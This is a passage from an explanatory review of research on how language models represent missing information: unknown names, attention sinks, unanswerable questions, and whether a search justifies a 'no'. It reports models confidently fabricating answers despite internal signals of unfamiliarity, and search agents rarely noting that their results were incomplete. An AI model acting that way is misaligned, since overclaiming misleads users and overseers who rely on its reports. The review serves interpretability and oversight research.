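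The signal also appears in newer models. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested twelve models from four families on 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones. Probes separated the real names from the invented ones in every family. In models with extra training on Polish, the scores also rose with an entity's popularity on Wikipedia, so the probes were measuring a degree of familiarity. In Gemma-4-12B, steering along a familiarity direction could raise the refusal rate for well-known entities from 24% to 100%, or reduce the rate for unknown ones from 73% to zero.

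Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the twelve models that refused without steering. Qwen3-14B's activations also separated invented names from real ones, but the model answered questions about obscure entities with confident fabrications. A model can therefore represent a name as unknown and still answer as if it were known. A probe would be useful to an overseer in this case because it could flag the unknown name when the model's answer doesn't.

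### An active signal or a missing one

Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-entity feature is evidence for the own-signal hypothesis, since it is active on unfamiliar names and mostly inactive on familiar ones. The probes are weaker evidence, because they could succeed by detecting familiarity alone.

The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku is closer to the missing-signal hypothesis, in which only a successful lookup produces a signal. The "can't answer" features are active before the model has processed any name, and they stay active unless recognition suppresses them. The "unknown name" features seem to work similarly, switching on whenever a name appears and off if the model recognises it. So a feature can be active for an unknown name because nothing has turned it off, without any part of the model having detected a failure.

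Qwen3-1.7B appears to have the opposite default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked it 784 factual questions. It refused 147, all about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions mentioned a year. It never refused an obscure question about earlier events, although it got about two-thirds of those wrong. Kazei searched 32,768 autoencoder features. One was active on every refusal and promotes the word "As", which opens the model's stock phrase about its knowledge cutoff. No feature marked the wrong answers, which looked like ordinary attempts with a fact missing.

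The search found no marker, as the missing-signal hypothesis predicts, but it could have missed one because the autoencoder captured only about half the variation in the activations. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions that it did not answer correctly. Kazei suggests that the default depends on how developers train a model after its initial training. If so, a probe for failed lookups may have to be rebuilt for each model.

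Unknown names can't fully settle which hypothesis is right, because these studies have no condition in which the model saw a name and did not try to recognise it. One could compare an unknown name with a text that contains no name, but then a probe could succeed by detecting whether a name is present. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the attention heads that fetch facts about an entity attend less to unknown names, and that adding the unknown-entity direction reduces their attention even to known names. The feature thus seems to act before the model retrieves any facts, so it may represent a judgment that there is nothing to look up rather than a judgment that a search found nothing.

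### Concepts that do not exist

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested what models say about things that do not exist. They recombined parts of real terms and names into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and kept only those with no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked 23 models about all or some of these concepts. In some questions they asked whether the concept exists, and in others they took its existence for granted, for example by asking what it means. They counted any reply in which the model did not abstain as a hallucination.

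The wording of the question made a large difference. These are the hallucination rates for invented technical terms:

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |

Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Most could identify a term as nonexistent when asked directly, but explained it anyway when the question was worded as if the term existed. Similarly, "describe the vulnerability in this file" may get a different answer from "is there a vulnerability in this file?", even if the model internally represents the absence of a vulnerability in both cases.

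Some models flag a problem with a request and answer it anyway. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models by asking them to write code for impossible tasks or with plausible components that do not exist. Only 4% of the hallucinated answers from the two oldest models included a warning that something was wrong, compared with 29% of those from the three models that hallucinated least.

Jung and Gonen also say that chat products that search the web before answering often correctly decline to answer questions about invented concepts, probably because the search returns no matches. The model then doesn't have to detect a gap in its own memory, since the empty result is in the text it reads. They add that search helps less with rare terms, which may return a few matches that the model misuses.

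A rare term can also refer to something that exists but that the model does not know of. Across models and question types, how often models abstained on invented concepts correlated strongly with how often they abstained on rare real ones (0.78), and only weakly with how often they abstained on common ones (0.31). Jung and Gonen see this as an advantage, because invented concepts can stand in for rare ones in tests. It also means that abstaining is poor evidence that a thing does not exist. Their definition of "non-existent" has a milder form of the same problem, since it relies on a search that found no match. When they rechecked some of the concepts with a web search, it flagged 4.6% as existing.

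A model's failure to recognise a name is evidence that the thing doesn't exist only if the model would probably recognise the name if it did. We can reasonably assume this for Norlandia, since training data drawn from much of the web covers every country. We can't assume it for a little-known Polish writer, yet a probe that detects only unfamiliarity could give both names the same score.

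## When the text in front of the model lacks the item

A code review depends mostly on the file in the model's input and only partly on what the model learned in training. The model searches that file through attention, the part of each layer that moves information between positions. The arithmetic of attention gives some support to the missing-signal hypothesis, because attention tends to contribute almost nothing both when nothing in the text matches and when the model isn't searching.

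### Attention as a lookup

Each layer contains many attention heads, which work in parallel. At every position, a head computes three vectors from the activation there:

- the *query*, which represents what this position needs from the rest of the text
- the *key*, which represents what this position contains, in a form that queries can match
- the *value*, which is the information this position passes on when another position attends to it

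When the model processes a token, the head compares that token's query *q* with the key *k*ᵢ of every token so far and gives each one a score:

*s*ᵢ = *q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*

Here *d* is the number of entries in the query. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

*w*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + … + e^(*s*ₙ))

Finally, the head multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, and writes the total into the residual stream.

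Suppose a head's query matches hard-coded passwords, and the text has only four tokens. The password scores 8, the first token of the prompt scores 4, and two ordinary tokens score 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 2,981, 54.6, 1 and 1, which add up to about 3,038. The password gets 98% of the weight and the first token gets most of the rest, so the head passes on the password's value almost unchanged.

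If a third ordinary token that scores 0 replaces the password, the total falls to 57.6. The first token gets 95% of the weight, and the three ordinary tokens get 1.7% each. Softmax weights always add up to 1, so the head can't directly represent "no match" by leaving its weight unassigned.

The weights also depend only on the differences between scores, so a text in which every token matches can produce the same weights as one in which none does. For example, four tokens get 25% each whether they all score 8 or all score 0.

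### Where the weight goes when nothing matches

A token that takes up a head's weight in this way is called an *attention sink*. It is often the first token or a special formatting token. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. A *no-op sink* has a value close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. A *broadcast sink* has a value of ordinary size, so the head adds the same vector at every position that attends to it.

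If the first token in the example is a no-op sink and every other value has length 1, the head's output has a length of about 0.98 when the password is there and at most 0.05 when it isn't. A head that isn't searching for anything in this text, because its query matches none of the ordinary tokens, also has scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0, so its output is the same as after the failed search. This is the single-head version of what the missing-signal hypothesis describes.

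Fesser and colleagues prove that a sink of this kind must have a small value. Suppose the sink takes at least 1 − *ε* of the weight, the head's output is no longer than *δ*, and no token has a value longer than *V*. The length of the sink's value is then at most

(*δ* + *εV*) / (1 − *ε*)

With *ε* = 0.05, *δ* = 0.02 and *V* = 1, the limit is about 0.07. The researchers also trained a single head to copy some tokens and output nothing for others, depending on a feature of the token. In every run they tested, the head learned to use a sink with a value near zero, although it could in principle have spread its weight so that several values cancelled out.

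They then looked for both kinds of sink in large image models. In the largest version of Meta's DINOv2, most sinks in early and middle layers had values less than a fifth of the normal length. Sinks in deeper layers had values of normal length and added nearly the same vector everywhere. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero barely changed the model's final representation of the image. Giving the sink an ordinary token's value disrupted that representation, as did blocking attention to the sink, which forces the attention weight onto other tokens.

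Fesser and colleagues did not test language models, in which attention runs only backwards through the text. Long inputs also complicate the four-token example. In a file of 2,300 ordinary tokens that each score 0, a sink with a score of 4 would get only 2% of the weight, and the head's output would be close to an average of the whole file. The sink would need a score of about 10.7 to get 95% of the weight.

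Some newer designs give each head a gate that can shut off its output. In the image models, gating eliminated the no-op sinks that the researchers could detect but increased the number of broadcast-like ones. A gate lets a head add nothing without using a sink, but that still doesn't signal that the search failed.

Attention can produce an active signal for absence if the fallback token has a nonzero value. Suppose the fallback token scores 4 and has a value of +1 along some feature, while another token scores 8 and has a value of −1. The head writes about +0.95 when the higher-scoring token is missing from the text and about −0.96 when it is present. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) calls this pattern an absence rule and gives examples from a model's first attention layer. One of these features is active unless the word "twitter" appears and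 draws attention away from the token that activates the feature.

This feature works the same way as the default "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which stay on until the model recognises a name. It has the same drawback when used as evidence of a search, because it is also active in texts where the model has no reason to look for the word.

### Searching a list

A head's query might distinguish an empty search from no search even if its output can't. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied how a 70-billion-parameter Llama model picks an item from a list, for example when asked to find the fruit. They identified a group of middle-layer heads, fewer than 2% of the model's heads, that attend from the end of the prompt to the items that fit the description.

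To test what these *filter heads* do, the researchers copied queries from one prompt to another:

1. They ran the model on a list followed by a request for the fruit, and saved the heads' queries at the end of the prompt.
2. They ran it on a different list followed by a request for the vehicle. This list also contained a fruit.
3. They ran the second prompt again with the saved queries in place of its own.

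In the third run, the heads attended to the fruit, and in 86% of cases the model rated the fruit as the most likely answer on the list. The query therefore represents the property the model is searching for in a form that works on other lists. The query also worked across languages.

Sen Sharma and colleagues then took queries from prompts whose list contained no matching item. Copying these queries into a second prompt still made the model choose the kind of item the first prompt asked for 80% of the time. So after a failed search for a fruit, the heads' queries still represent "fruit". A prompt that never mentions fruit should not produce the same query, but the researchers did not test whether this difference could be used to detect searches.

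A probe could combine this evidence of searching with the lack of a match to detect an empty search. The researchers also showed that a filter head's query can serve as a probe without training, by measuring how well it matches the key of a given word. But the query shows only what the model was searching for, not how much of the text the search covered.

The task closest to a security review asked whether a list contains any item of a given kind. The filter heads mattered very little for this task. The researchers disabled them by letting the end of the prompt receive information through these heads only from the first token, which is usually an attention sink. They tested only examples the model had originally answered correctly. With the heads disabled, accuracy at picking out an item fell to 22.5%, but accuracy on the existence questions was still 98.6%, compared with 99.2% when they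 disabled random heads instead.

This result counts against a simple version of the missing-signal hypothesis. If the model answered "no" because its filter heads had found nothing, then disabling them should have turned its "yes" answers into "no". The model must have some other way of deciding whether an item exists, which the study did not identify. Disabling the heads had an intermediate effect on counting, where accuracy dropped to 89.8%.

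The order of the prompt also changes how the model searches. When the question comes before the list, copying the query has almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that in this case the model checks each item as it reads it and stores the result with the item, as a flag that marks a match. To test this, they gave one item its activations from a question it satisfied, and gave every other item its activations from questions it did not satisfy. The model chose the item with the planted flag, even though it was the wrong answer both to the question in the prompt and to the question whose final activations they had copied in. When the question came after the list, the planted flag had little influence.

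A request for a security review usually comes before the code, so the model may rely more on flags than on filter heads. In that case, neither an empty search nor reading the file without any instruction would leave a flag on any item. The two cases would differ only if the model also marks items it has checked and rejected. The experiment tested only whether a positive flag attracts the answer, so it does not settle this. Training a probe to separate rejected items from the same items in a prompt with no question could test it.

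Code may also be a harder case. The filter heads worked well for categories such as fruits and professions, but when the query was for words that rhyme with a given word, copying it succeeded only 4% of the time. Many vulnerabilities depend on how several lines interact, so recognizing one is less like judging the category of a single word.

### Spotting what someone has removed

If attention makes absences hard to represent, models should be worse at noticing that something is missing than at noticing that something is there. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asking them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 examples include poems, sequences of numbers, and pull requests (proposed changes to a program). A model can solve the task by searching the copy for each original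 line and listing the lines it doesn't find.

The researchers scored the lists with F1, which combines precision, the share of listed lines that are missing, and recall, the share of missing lines that the model listed. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. If ten lines are missing and a model lists eight lines, six of which are missing, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 67%.

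A few lines of ordinary code could do the task perfectly, but the best of the 14 models tested in 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, averaged 71.2%. No model scored above 40% on pull requests.

Fu and colleagues compared this with a reversed task in which they inserted lines from Harry Potter and asked three of the models to find them. The models scored close to 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests. Their scores for missing lines were 56.9% lower on average. The comparison isn't perfect, because a line about wizards stands out, so a model can spot it without consulting the original.

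In a further test, the researchers marked each gap in the copy with the words "missing line" or with a row of underlines. Across both markers, scores rose by 35.7% on average. These are the F1 scores before and after adding the "missing line" marker:

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 → 87.4 | 91.4 → 97.7 | 35.7 → 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2 → 50.4 | 45.0 → 59.2 | 31.3 → 46.8 |
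| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 → 60.7 | 58.7 → 78.9 | 29.0 → 46.8 |

Fu and colleagues suggest that a gap is hard to notice because it has no key for a query to match, and that a marker supplies one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI judges that overlook omissions in clinical notes, cites it. The results fit this explanation, but a marker also lets the model skip comparing the two texts line by line. It can instead go to each marker and copy the line from the same place in the original.

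Other results suggest that models do better when they can replace an absence with something present. Reasoning models often wrote several times more text than the document contained, and Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were reconstructing it. This raised scores by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 extra tokens. Scores on poems and number sequences fell when the instruction came after the documents. That would make sense if models check lines as they read, as Llama seems to do when the question comes before the list. However, nobody has examined the activations behind these scores.

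The 2025 scores are now out of date. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing evaluations, reran the benchmark with Claude 4 Sonnet. The model scored about 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences. Its replies were limited to 4,096 tokens, which is shorter than the average poem in the benchmark, so it usually couldn't write out the whole poem before answering. On pull requests, it scored 23.4% and 44.7% in two versions of the test that used different code written from the same paper, so that score depends heavily on the details of the setup.

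Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025, and nobody appears to have published AbsenceBench scores for the leading models of late 2026. But if a model can score almost 100% on two of the three tasks, the lack of a key for a gap makes missing lines harder, but not impossible, to find. Something is always missing in the benchmark, so it does not test whether a model can compare two identical documents and correctly report that nothing is missing.

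A small test from September 2026 gives some idea of how newer models handle a missing item. *Calling the AI bluff*, by the online marketplace Earn Honest Dollar, describes 42 pairs of web pages that differ by a single row. Only one page in each pair contains a given fact, such as the current price, but both contain a decoy, such as an old price. The marketplace's operators asked models to extract the fact and counted how often the models invented one when it was missing.

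Gemini 3.8 Flash invented 1 of 36 missing facts, GPT-6 Luna invented 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol invented 6 when the prompt told them to leave missing fields empty and not to guess. Without that instruction, they invented 14, 25 and 30. Each model had only one run, so small differences between models mean little, but the instruction had a large effect. Models that can often detect that a field is missing still tend to fill it in unless the prompt says they may leave it empty.

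The paired pages would also be useful for training a probe. Because the pages in each pair are nearly identical and the request is the same, the probe could not succeed by detecting length or topic. A researcher would still have to add a condition in which the model reads the page for some other purpose.

### Neurons that respond to an absence

Some models have components that become more active when something is missing. In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-v1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They made 600 pairs of images that differ in one element, such as a dog lying in a meadow and a dog lying on a bed. For each image, they asked one question that mentions only what the image shows and one that mentions the element from the other image.

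The researchers then measured the individual neurons in the model's multilayer perceptrons as it read the word in question, such as "meadow". For each neuron, they divided the range of activation values into bins and compared how often the values fell into each bin when the thing was in the image, *P*(*k*), and when it was absent, *A*(*k*):

score = 1 − Σ √(*P*(*k*) · *A*(*k*))

The score is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose there are two bins, strongly active and not, and a neuron is strongly active for 10% of present words and 90% of absent ones. The sum over the bins is √0.09 + √0.09 = 0.6, so the score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

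High-scoring neurons were most common in the middle layers. They were strongly active when a word did not match the image and less active when it did, whatever the word was. The pattern for "woman" in an image without a woman was more like the pattern for "boy" in an image without a boy than like the pattern for "woman" in an image with one. This result is closer to the own-signal hypothesis than anything in the arithmetic of attention is. Similarly, in 2012 Katharina Merten and Andreas Nieder reported neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex that become more active when the animal decides that no stimulus has appeared.

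LLaVA makes little use of this signal. It answered correctly only 48.0% of the time when the correct answer was "no", compared with 95.2% when it was "yes". When Kim and colleagues set 900 high-scoring neurons to zero, about a quarter of one percent of the total, accuracy on the "no" questions fell to 41.5%. Doubling those neurons' activity instead raised it to 50.5%. Changing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect, so the high-scoring neurons do contribute to the answer.

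It is also unclear whether these neurons signal an empty search. In the example pair, the dog is visibly on a bed, which is direct evidence that it isn't in a meadow. The neurons might therefore be responding to a conflict between the word and the image, and a clean file presents no such conflict. A better test would ask about an object that could be anywhere in the picture, such as keys in a cluttered room.

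### Questions the text can't answer

The most direct evidence about searches of a text that find nothing comes from studies of *unanswerable questions*. In these studies, a model receives a passage and a question, and the passage may not contain the answer. For example, one passage explains that Norman architecture came before Early Gothic, and the question is what came after Early Gothic. The passage covers the right topic, so the model has to search it to establish that the answer is missing.

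In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked whether models register that a question is unanswerable even when they make up an answer. They tested three models with between 11 and 30 billion parameters. One, Google's Flan-T5, scored an F1 of 5.7% at declining unanswerable questions that people had typed into Google. Telling it that some questions might be unanswerable raised the score to 85.6%, a change similar in size to the one in the web-page test.

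The researchers then trained a linear probe on 800 examples, using the last-layer activation at the first token of the reply. The probe could separate answerable from unanswerable questions even when the prompt gave no hint, and a probe trained on one dataset also worked on the others. Using the last layer is a weakness, because that layer determines the model's next word and the probe could be detecting how the reply is about to begin.

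Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, read the activations slightly earlier. They used the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply, when the model has processed the passage and the question but has not started to write. They took 4,000 examples from each of four datasets and worked with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. For each layer and position, they computed a candidate direction by subtracting the mean activation for answerable questions from the mean for unanswerable ones, much as Marks and Tegmark did with true and false statements. To choose one, the researchers told the model to reply "unanswerable" when the passage did not contain the answer, and added each candidate to the model's activations. They then measured the probability *p* that the reply began with the first token of that word.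 A candidate's score was the average of

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and they kept the one with the highest score. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 2.2. The best directions came from layers near the middle of each model. To classify a new question, the researchers measured how far its activation lies along the chosen direction and called it unanswerable if the result exceeded a threshold.

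On the dataset used to find the direction, this method reached an average F1 of 83.7% for Llama and 82.4% for Gemma. A trained linear classifier did slightly better, at 86.5% and 87.8%. But the direction transferred better to unfamiliar datasets, where the share of unanswerable questions it detected dropped by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for the classifier.

The direction's remaining errors on unfamiliar datasets came largely from the threshold. The direction still separated the two kinds of question, but the best threshold varied between datasets. When Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold for each dataset, scores were on average only 2.6% lower than with a direction from the same dataset. An overseer who moved such a probe from encyclopedia passages to source code would therefore need some labelled code reviews, at least to set the threshold. Some of the measured errors also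 came from mistakes in the datasets, since 26 of the 100 misclassified questions that the researchers checked by hand had the wrong label.

In steering tests, adding the direction at the highest strength made the models decline 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it at the same strength reduced these figures to 19.4% and 2.0%. This shows that the direction controls whether the models decline to answer, but not that it represents a judgment that the passage lacks the answer. The researchers selected it for how strongly it made the model write "unanswerable", and a direction that only produced that word would pass the same test.

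Results on other kinds of question support this more cautious reading. With a reset threshold, the same directions reached an F1 of 71% to 79% on a dataset whose unanswerable questions are subjective, philosophical or scientifically unsettled. These questions come without a passage to search, so a direction that works on them seems to represent something broader, such as "I can't give an answer". F1 was only 59% to 62% on questions with false assumptions, which are closer to asking for "the vulnerability" in a file that has none.

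Like comparisons of clean and flawed code, these studies can't distinguish the two hypotheses. A study could do so by keeping the same passages and questions but giving the model a task that provides no reason to look for the answer, such as translating the question into French. If unanswerable questions then scored like answerable ones, and only failed searches scored high, the direction would mark an empty search. If unanswerable questions still scored high during translation, the direction would mark only the lack of an answer.

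### Reasoning models that answer anyway

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which gives them more chances to notice that something is missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems that other researchers had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary condition. In one problem, the model has to evaluate an expression containing the undefined symbol ⊗. The prompt included an instruction to write "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

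Even so, the weakest model declined only 16.9% of the unsolvable problems, and the best, Qwen3-14B, declined 54.2%. When a model failed to decline, it either invented the missing information and gave an answer or kept returning to the same problem until it reached the 10,000-token limit, sometimes after writing that the question might lack information.

Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on the output of models' attention heads during reasoning to tell solvable from unsolvable problems. A problem's score at any point was the average over all the tokens so far. Accuracy rose steadily during the reasoning and ended above 80% for most of the models. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had kept repeating the same reasoning, it could correctly answer "I don't know" at one of these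 points.

The paper's title says that the models err "knowingly", but these results don't establish that. Late in the reasoning, a probe may be detecting what the model has already written, such as a remark that a condition is missing. Early probe accuracy would be better evidence of an unstated judgment, but it was lower. The researchers also asked the interrupted models why the problem was unsolvable, and the models often gave the right reason. But they may have found the flaw only after the question revealed that there was one.

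The signal was still useful. Liu and colleagues built a system that monitors a model's activations during reasoning and encourages it to decline when they indicate that the problem is unsolvable. With this system, the weakest model declined 60.9% of the unsolvable problems, up from 16.9%, and Qwen3-14B declined 78.2%. Accuracy on the solvable problems fell by only one or two percentage points for both. The added refusals were mostly well founded, since Qwen3-14B gave the correct reason on 69.0% of the unsolvable problems, up from 48.2%.

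## Whether the search covered enough to justify a "no"

Failing to find something is evidence that it is absent only to the extent that the search would have found it if it were there. A developer who searches a file for "password" and gets no match has learned little about whether the file contains a secret key under another name. Similarly, a model that finds no flaw in a file needs to estimate how good the search was before it can soundly conclude that there is none.

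### How much an empty search proves

Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the item is there, and let *d* be the chance that the search finds it if it is. Assume that the search never raises a false alarm. It can then come up empty in two ways. Either the item is there and the search missed it, with probability *p*(1 − *d*), or the item is absent, with probability 1 − *p*. So

P(present | not found) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

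Suppose *p* is 0.3. A thorough search with *d* = 0.9 leaves a probability of 0.03/0.73, or about 4%. A cursory search with *d* = 0.2 leaves 0.24/0.94, or about 26%, close to the 30% before any search.

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds:

odds after the search = odds before the search × (1 − *d*)

A second search multiplies the odds again if its misses are independent of the first search's. About ten independent cursory searches would match one thorough search, since 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11. But a model that rereads a file in the same way will probably miss the same flaw again, so rereading adds little.

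If the item is equally likely to be anywhere, *d* is the coverage *c* (the share of possible places that the search examined) multiplied by *r*, the chance of recognising the item in a place the search examined. In the security audit described earlier, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of 100 files. Even if it recognised 90% of the flaws in those files, *d* would be only 0.37, and a prior of 30% would fall only to 21%.

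### Closed and open worlds

Database researchers faced a version of this problem in the 1970s. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, distinguished two ways to treat a statement that a program can't derive from its database. Under the *closed-world assumption*, the program treats the statement as false. For example, if an airline's database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, the program treats the flight as not connecting them. Under the *open-world assumption*, the program treats the statement as unknown.

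The closed-world assumption presumes total knowledge of the subject, as Reiter points out, so it is reasonable for an airline, which has a record of all its own flights. But it can produce contradictions. Suppose a database records that a password is in file A or file B, but not which. The program can't prove that the password is in A, so it concludes that the password isn't there, and it reaches the same conclusion about B. Together, these conclusions contradict the record. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent database made up only of *Horn clauses*, a restricted form of statement that excludes such either-or records.

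*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes a related rule, under which a program may infer that a statement is false if every possible proof of it fails. A program that gives up after three attempts has not met this condition. A code reviewer can rarely meet it either, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a file could be flawed.

### A test of when "no" is justified

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested whether language models can distinguish a justified "no" from "unknown". In every example in their benchmark, CROWN-QA, the evidence does not mention the item in question. Let *S*(*q*) be the scope of the question and *S*(*E*) the scope of the evidence. The answer "no" is correct only if the evidence is complete for *S*(*E*) and

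*S*(*q*) ⊆ *S*(*E*)

which means that everything the question asks about lies within what the evidence covers. For example, a question asks whether any paper at a fictional conference, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. A list of titles without that phrase justifies a "no" if it is the official index for the whole conference. The same titles don't justify a "no" if they are the top 20 results of a keyword search, or if they are the complete index of the main track only.

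The benchmark separates two errors. *Over-closure* is answering "no" when the coverage doesn't justify it, and *under-closure* is answering "unknown" when the coverage does justify "no". A model that always says "no" would have an over-closure rate of 100% and an under-closure rate of zero.

The main part of the benchmark, CROWN-Synth, has 2,500 matched pairs about academic records, grants, drug warnings, legal rules and catalogues. The two members of a pair have the same question and the same listed facts, and differ only in the coverage. In half of the pairs, the second member's evidence is partial. In the other half, it is complete for the wrong scope. Min and colleagues also varied how the text conveys coverage, in four regimes:

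- L1, explicit: the text says outright that the list is complete
- L2, paraphrased: the text conveys the same thing in other words, for example by calling the list an official registry
- L3, implicit: the type of source is the only clue, such as a "master index" or a "highlights digest"
- L4, adversarial: the text mentions a complete source, but this doesn't establish that the evidence shown is complete

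They tested Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B with seven prompts. The simplest asked for a label without explaining when each applies. Four others stated the rule, three of them with an added instruction. The last two asked for a "certificate", in which the model writes down the scope of the question, then the coverage of the evidence, and finally whether the second is complete for the first. Each cell below gives the over-closure rate followed by the under-closure rate:

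| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37.2% / 21.6% | 40.8% / 11.8% | 76.0% / 0.9% |
| Rule | 26.9% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| Rule, reasoning step by step | 27.9% / 4.4% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 24.8% / 4.9% |
| Rule, "unknown" if uncertain | 13.0% / 30.6% | 12.1% / 21.7% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
| Rule, checking its first answer | 8.8% / 42.3% | 16.6% / 13.1% | 51.8% / 2.0% |
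| Certificate | 20.4% / 14.0% | 13.3% / 11.0% | 55.6% / 1.9% |
| Certificate, reasoning step by step | 24.6% / 4.0% | 17.6% / 6.6% | 40.3% / 1.6% |

Without the rule, all three models leaned towards "no". Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped overall, but several prompts mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. For instance, asking Qwen to check its first answer cut over-closure from 26.9% to 8.8% but raised under-closure from 13.2% to 42.3%.

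Partial evidence misled the models more than evidence with the wrong scope. Without the rule, Haiku answered "no" to both members of 67.9% of the pairs with partial evidence, compared with 13.3% of the pairs with a scope mismatch. The wording of the coverage also made a very large difference. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models got both members of a complete-versus-partial pair right this often:

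| Model | L1, explicit | L2, paraphrased | L3, implicit | L4, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.9% | 97.1% | 8.7% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 15.1% | 75.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 6.4% | 61.5% |

The models can apply the rule when the text states how much the source covers, but not when they have to infer this from the kind of source. Nearly all the L3 failures were over-closure, meaning that the model answered "no" when the correct answer was "unknown". With the same prompt, the models correctly answered "no" for at least 91% of the complete sources, but "unknown" for only 7% to 22% of the partial ones.

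Even if phrases such as "briefing summary" are vague, that does not justify a "no", because "unknown" is also the correct answer when coverage is ambiguous. Vagueness would better justify answering "unknown" about a "master index", which the models seldom did. One could still object that the correct labels come from the benchmark's design rather than from human judges.

The certificates partly show where the errors arise. Min and colleagues checked the three parts in order and recorded the first one that was wrong. The first wrong part was the description of what the evidence covered in 50.1% of Qwen's errors, 45.4% of Haiku's and 72.0% of Gemma's. In about a quarter of each model's errors, the model misread the scope of the question. In the rest, both descriptions were right but the final judgment was wrong. These made up 25.5% of errors for Qwen, 30.7% for Haiku and only 1.3% for Gemma.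 All of these are errors in what the models wrote. A model could represent the coverage correctly and still describe it wrongly, and nobody has examined the activations to check whether this happens.

The pattern held on real documents, though less uniformly. CROWN-Real has 533 sets of three examples, drawn from language-technology conference proceedings and US drug labels. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Haiku correctly judged 100% of the complete conference indexes and 98.1% of those with too narrow a scope, but only 27.8% of the partial ones. Given the rule alone, Qwen made the opposite error, answering "unknown" to every question about the proceedings, including those with a complete index.

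The drug labels include a "Highlights" section, which states that it does not contain all the information a prescriber needs. With step-by-step reasoning, the models correctly answered "unknown" for 85% to 100% of these sections. As in L1, they did well when the text stated that information was missing.

In a code review, thoroughly reviewing one file when the question concerns the whole program is like searching the narrow index. Treating a handful of search results as the whole program is like relying on the highlights digest. Neither the review nor the search results usually include a statement that something is missing.

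### When the model does the searching

In CROWN-QA, someone else has already gathered the evidence, but an agent that searches for itself could in principle track its own coverage. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested how well recent agents find every document in a collection that fits a description, such as every medical paper that reports a kidney injury as a drug reaction, or every rejected program in a set of submissions. The ten collections contain between about 4,700 and 291,000 documents, and around 5% of the documents match.

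The agents seem to miss most matching documents because they don't examine enough of the collection. When the researchers gave them 100 documents per task, half of which matched, all the agents scored an F1 of 93% to 94%. When the agents had to search samples containing half of each collection, GPT-6.1-Sol found 62.8% of the matching documents and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.9%. As the collections grew from a tenth of their full size, the share found by the two OpenAI models fell from 80% to 48.4% for one and from 84.3% to 53.1% for the other. A much weaker model, GPT-6-Luna, found 80.8% when a fixed program made it classify every document.

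The two OpenAI agents relied on text-matching rules and used 6% to 8% as many tokens as the collections contain. Zhang and colleagues report that these agents rarely mentioned that their results might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of a collection. Suppose a user asks such an agent to find a document that has a 30% chance of existing, and the agent has a 62.8% chance of finding it if it exists. If the agent finds nothing, the probability that the document exists is still about 14%.

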